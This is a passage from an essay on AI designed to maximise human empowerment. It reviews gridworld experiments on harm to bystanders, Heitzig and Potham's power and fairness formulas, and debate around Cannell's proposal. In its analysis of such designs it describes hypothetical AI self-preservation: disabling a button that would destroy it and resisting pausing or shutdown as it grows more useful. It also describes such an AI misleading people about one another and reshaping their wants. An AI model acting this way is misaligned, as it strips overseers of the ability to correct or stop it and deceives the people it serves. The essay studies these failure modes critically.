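| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three turns | 27% | 96% |

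One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the game. Another left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing the bystander did nothing for the user. None of the assistants had any reason to harm the bystander, but they ignored what the bystander lost.

More capable assistants were not always worse for bystanders. The assistants that could freeze people did the least damage when they aimed at the user's empowerment and the most when they aimed at the user's goal. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-seeking assistants treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment-seeking assistants assumed that the bystander would move at random, so they had already allowed for those movements and had less reason to prevent them.

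The grids are tiny, the assistants looked only three moves ahead, and the bystanders never learned to get out of the way. A random assistant may also free a trapped bystander by accident, so some bystanders might have done no better with no assistant. Still, the results are good evidence that raising one person's power can unintentionally reduce another's.

An obvious remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on 106 layouts where an assistant working only for the user had reduced the bystander's power. The change increased the bystander's power in 52% of the layouts and made no significant difference in the others, but users reached their own goals significantly less often. People who pay for an assistant may well prefer one that works only for them.

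### A measure of power for many people

A simple sum also treats an extra bit as equally valuable whether it goes to a prisoner or a president. Heitzig and Potham propose a measure that gives more weight to people with little power. They begin with one person, whose power in state s is

W(s) = log₂ Σ V(s, g)^ζ, taking the sum over every possible goal g.

A goal is any set of states the person might want to reach, and V(s, g) is the probability that they would reach it if they tried. Setting ζ above 1 favours reliability. With ζ = 2, someone sure to reach whichever of two goals they pick has log₂ (1 + 1), or 1 bit, of power. Someone with four possible goals but a 50% chance of reaching whichever one they pick has log₂ (4 × 1/4), or 0 bits.

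The measure also allows for human mistakes. In the model, people act partly from habit and partly by reasoning, and when they reason they are more likely, but not certain, to pick a better option over a worse one. Having very many options can therefore reduce their power. The best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably the person chooses. With ζ = 2, this is about 6 options when β is 2 and about 19 when β is 3. By contrast, an AI that maximised Klyubin's measure would offer as many options as it could.

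For a whole population, the AI's score is

U(s) = −(Σ 2^(−ξW))^η, taking the sum over every person.

The numbers ξ and η control how strongly the AI avoids inequality between people and between times. If both are 1, two people with 3 bits each give a score of −(1/8 + 1/8), or −0.25. If one has 1 bit and the other has 5, the total is the same but the score is −(1/2 + 1/32), or about −0.53, so the AI would prefer the equal division.

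The AI chooses higher-scoring actions more often, but it does not always choose the highest-scoring one. Heitzig and Potham hope this will limit the harm if the measure leaves out something important about power. This is a sensible precaution, but designers still have to decide how strongly the AI should favor higher scores.

Their experiment used a small grid with a robot and one simulated person behind a locked door. The person wanted to reach a green square, but the robot had no information about that goal and treated every open cell as a possible one. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way. So an AI can learn to help in this way without guessing what someone wants, at least when one locked door is the only serious obstacle.

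Heitzig and Potham also worked out what such an AI would do in other simple situations. It would often make binding promises about how it will respond to commands, because people can plan better when they know what to expect. But it might mislead people about one another. If neighbours would maintain a shared well only because each wrongly believed the others were doing their part, the AI could have a reason to keep them believing it. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for gaps between what people expect of each other and what they do.

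The AI would probably disable any button that destroyed it, because people would permanently lose its help. It would usually let people pause it, but not if they depended on it too much. So the more useful the AI became, the more reason it would have to stop people from switching it off. Heitzig and Potham aren't sure this is undesirable, since the AI would do it only when it increased human power overall. But people might want to switch the AI off because it measured power wrongly, and it would use that same measure to decide whether to let them.

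### Fairness between people and over time

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, give a more systematic argument for equations of this kind. They list conditions that a measure of everyone's power should meet and prove which formulas meet them. One condition is that moving some power from a stronger person to a weaker one is an improvement, as long as the first doesn't end up weaker than the second. Another is that adding an all-powerful person to the population makes no difference, because the aim is to prevent people from losing power. These and a few other conditions lead to

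P(s) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), taking the sum over every person,

where I is one person's power, which the paper measures in much the same way as before.

This formula partly protects a person's last choice. Suppose several people each have two options, and the AI takes one person's choice away. Heitzig and Potham prove that no gain for k of the others can make up for this if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. With ξ = 1, the value they chose in 2025, this guarantee covers gains for one other person but not for two. If three people have two options each, the AI can improve its score by leaving one with no choice and giving the other two more than four options each.

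Protecting one person against gains for 8 billion others would take a ξ of about 33. The AI would then give almost no weight to anyone except the least powerful person alive, who might be in a permanent coma and beyond its help. So designers have to choose a weak guarantee, an AI that neglects almost everyone, or some compromise between them, and the axioms don't determine which.

For power over time, one of the formulas that meets their conditions is

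T = −log₂ Σ γ^t 2^(−ηP), taking the sum over every future time t.

They choose this formula because it makes the AI avoid large swings in people's power. With η = 1 and γ close to 1, 2 bits now and 2 later give a T of about 1, while 1 bit now and 4 later give only about 0.83, despite more total bits. An AI using this formula would find it hard to justify keeping one generation nearly powerless to make the next very powerful.

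However, γ has to be below 1, so later people count for less. If γ is 0.99 a year, people living a century from now count about 37% as much as people living today. Heitzig and Potham include this impatience among their conditions, but many people would say it doesn't matter when someone lives.

### Saving up power and never spending it

Cannell makes a much bolder claim for empowerment. He thinks that a safe AI doesn't need a detailed model of our values, because power is useful for almost any long-term aim. If we plan far enough ahead, he argues, the best plan for gaining power and the best plan for getting what we value become nearly the same:

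best plan for Σ β^t P(t) ≈ best plan for Σ β^t V(t), as β approaches 1.

P(t) is our power at time t, V(t) is how much we value the state of the world at that time, and β is the weight on later times. An AI that increased our power, as a selfish AI would increase its own, would then serve our values without knowing what they were.

But plans that begin in the same way can end differently. If Ann wants to buy a boat and Ben wants to found an orchestra, both should probably save for several years. An AI that maximised their bank balances would help them both until they started to spend the money, and then it would try to stop them. Ann may be willing to wait for the boat, but a plan in which she never gets it is no use to her.

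Charlie Steiner makes this objection in a reply to the essay. He says an AI that wants him to be powerful will oppose his doing the things he wants power for, since doing them may use up that power. Cannell largely accepts this. He proposes that the AI learn directly what people want in the short term and use empowerment only for the long term, which explains the "almost" in his title. Designers would then have to decide where the long term begins. Another commenter points out that the AI will be short-sighted if they set the boundary too early, and will never let anyone spend money if they set it too late.

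The same commenter mentions tourists who go deep into the ocean in a submarine and protesters who tie themselves to trees. Both groups give up options on purpose to commit themselves to something. Cannell says the tourists are exchanging one kind of power for another, since they come back with knowledge and a good story. That may be true of some, but others would go even if they could never tell anyone about it.

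### Making people want power

An AI could also increase people's power by changing what they want. An AI that cared only about someone's power would prefer them to end up wanting power for its own sake, whether they started out kind or sadistic. Steiner compares this to rivers that all run into the same ocean. Another commenter imagines an AI that could spend Monday either gathering resources to give a person on Tuesday, or brainwashing that person into being hungrier for power, so that they gather more for themselves from Tuesday onwards. The commenter doesn't see how a formula for empowerment would favour the first option.

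Cannell's first answer is that a superhuman AI could make money much faster than any brainwashed human being, so it would have little reason to brainwash anyone. This doesn't address spending. A generous woman lowers her own power every time she gives money away, whoever earned it, and the AI could prevent that by making her stingy. His second answer is that the AI has to preserve people's identity, or it wouldn't be empowering the same people. Steiner replies that the AI would treat this as a limit to work around, and change him as much as it could while he still counted as himself.

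A mathematical result suggests that a person's control and their openness to change can conflict. According to SensorimotorAI's *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2026), the computer scientist David Abel has proved that no agent can have both the greatest possible empowerment and the greatest possible plasticity, which is roughly how much an agent's experience affects what it does. The proof covers only the maximum of each, so it doesn't show that every small gain in control makes people more rigid. But people who discover a new good usually have to let it change them. Someone who comes to love opera may give up several evenings a week and a lot of money, and an AI that maximised her control over her surroundings would have no reason to encourage that.

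Another reply to Cannell describes an AI that forces a person to sit in front of a box. The box scrambles whatever the person does into code and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. Every action leads to a different universe, so the person has enormous empowerment, but they can't tell which action leads where. Heitzig and Potham's measure handles this case better, because someone who can't work out what their actions will do is unlikely to reach any particular goal. This works only if the AI's model of the person reflects how baffling the box is.

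The author adds that people may want less power than they could have. They may fear that power will corrupt them, or they may not want to be able to destroy the Sun with a typo.

### The cruel and the kind

More options help a cruel person as readily as a kind one. On Heitzig and Potham's measure, being able to poison a reservoir adds as much to someone's own power as being able to clean it, if both are equally likely to succeed. The AI would also count what the victims lost, so it would have a reason to keep the poison away from anyone likely to use it. Heitzig and Potham expect the AI to be especially reluctant to supply the means of harming others, because it avoids inequality, but they offer no formal proof and say they have not studied how people affect one another's power.

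The AI would also have to predict who would use the poison. But it is supposed to consider all the goals a person might have, with no beliefs about which ones they actually have, so it couldn't tell a poisoner from a water engineer unless their habits differed. If we let it learn that one of them wants to kill people, it would no longer be ignorant of what people want.

Some cruelty hardly affects power, such as a nurse frightening a patient with advanced dementia. A measure of human power also leaves out animals. Cannell would consider extending empowerment to them, but then the AI would have to know what empowering an animal means. One commenter could not think how to spend a trillion dollars on empowering a pet turtle, though it would be much easier to say what would make the turtle comfortable.

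Kindness can even require reducing someone's power. A dying woman who asks for heavy sedation gives up the little control she has left to end her pain, and an AI that cared only about her power would refuse. A commenter called JenniferRM imagines deciding to die after five hundred years of climbing mountains and proving theorems. Cannell says that the AI would try to prevent this, and that any well-designed AI should. He imagines a happy man called Bob who becomes suicidal because of a brain tumour, and argues that the AI should do what Bob wanted before he was ill. This is persuasive about Bob, since removing the tumour would give him back a life he valued, but it doesn't apply to the dying woman, who isn't confused and can't be cured.

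### Does uncertainty favour keeping options open?

Cannell also argues from uncertainty. Human values change, and they are harder to predict the further ahead we look. Eventually we know so little about what people will want that we should prepare for almost anything, and he thinks this amounts to maximising their power. Kreps's diner prefers a longer menu for much the same reason, and Turner's measure also averages over many possible goals.

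Keeping options open is good advice for many decisions. We don't know what our great-grandchildren will enjoy, so it is better to leave them clean rivers, good libraries and some money than a large collection of our favourite records. But uncertainty is a reason to wait only while people are likely to learn enough to make up for the delay. Suppose a town can build either a school or a park on its last piece of open land. The right choice is worth 10 and the wrong one is worth nothing. Waiting a year would settle which is right but reduce the value by 1. If the council is 60% sure that it should build the school, building it now is worth 6 on average and waiting is worth 9, so it should wait. If it is 95% sure, building now is worth 9.5, so it should go ahead.

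In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, an AI takes orders from a person who makes a mistake 10% of the time. The AI asks for confirmation once and then obeys, which by their formula raises the person's ability to get what they want from about 0.89 to about 0.96. A second confirmation would lower it slightly, because of the delay and because the person might slip while confirming. This AI therefore has a good reason to stop asking and obey, which the copilot that hovered above the Moon lacked.

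We can also be fairly sure that people in the year 2300 won't enjoy agony, even though nobody knows what they will enjoy. Klyubin's measure leaves this out when it gives the 16 painful states as much weight as 16 pleasant ones.

We also cannot count options without deciding which differences matter. Suppose the woman in the first room, with her 16 states, also has a lamp she can switch on or off in any of them. If we count the lamp, she has 32 states and 5 bits, as many as the extra door gave her. The AI's designer has to decide whether a lamp is worth as much as a door. Heitzig and Potham avoid a list of important capabilities like Nussbaum's, partly because such a list is hard to compile. But a designer who decides which states to tell apart, and which goals to include, makes some of the same judgements less openly. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that these choices could lead an AI into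 convenient mistakes.

Heitzig and Potham also suggest a compromise in which the AI starts with no idea what people want and gradually gives more weight to the goals they seem to have. Once it was almost sure that nobody wants to be in agony, the door to the painful states would add almost nothing to its score. It would still keep some weight on goals that nobody had mentioned yet, so people could change their minds or discover something new. But the AI would then have to learn what people want, and it could make the mistakes that empowerment was meant to avoid.
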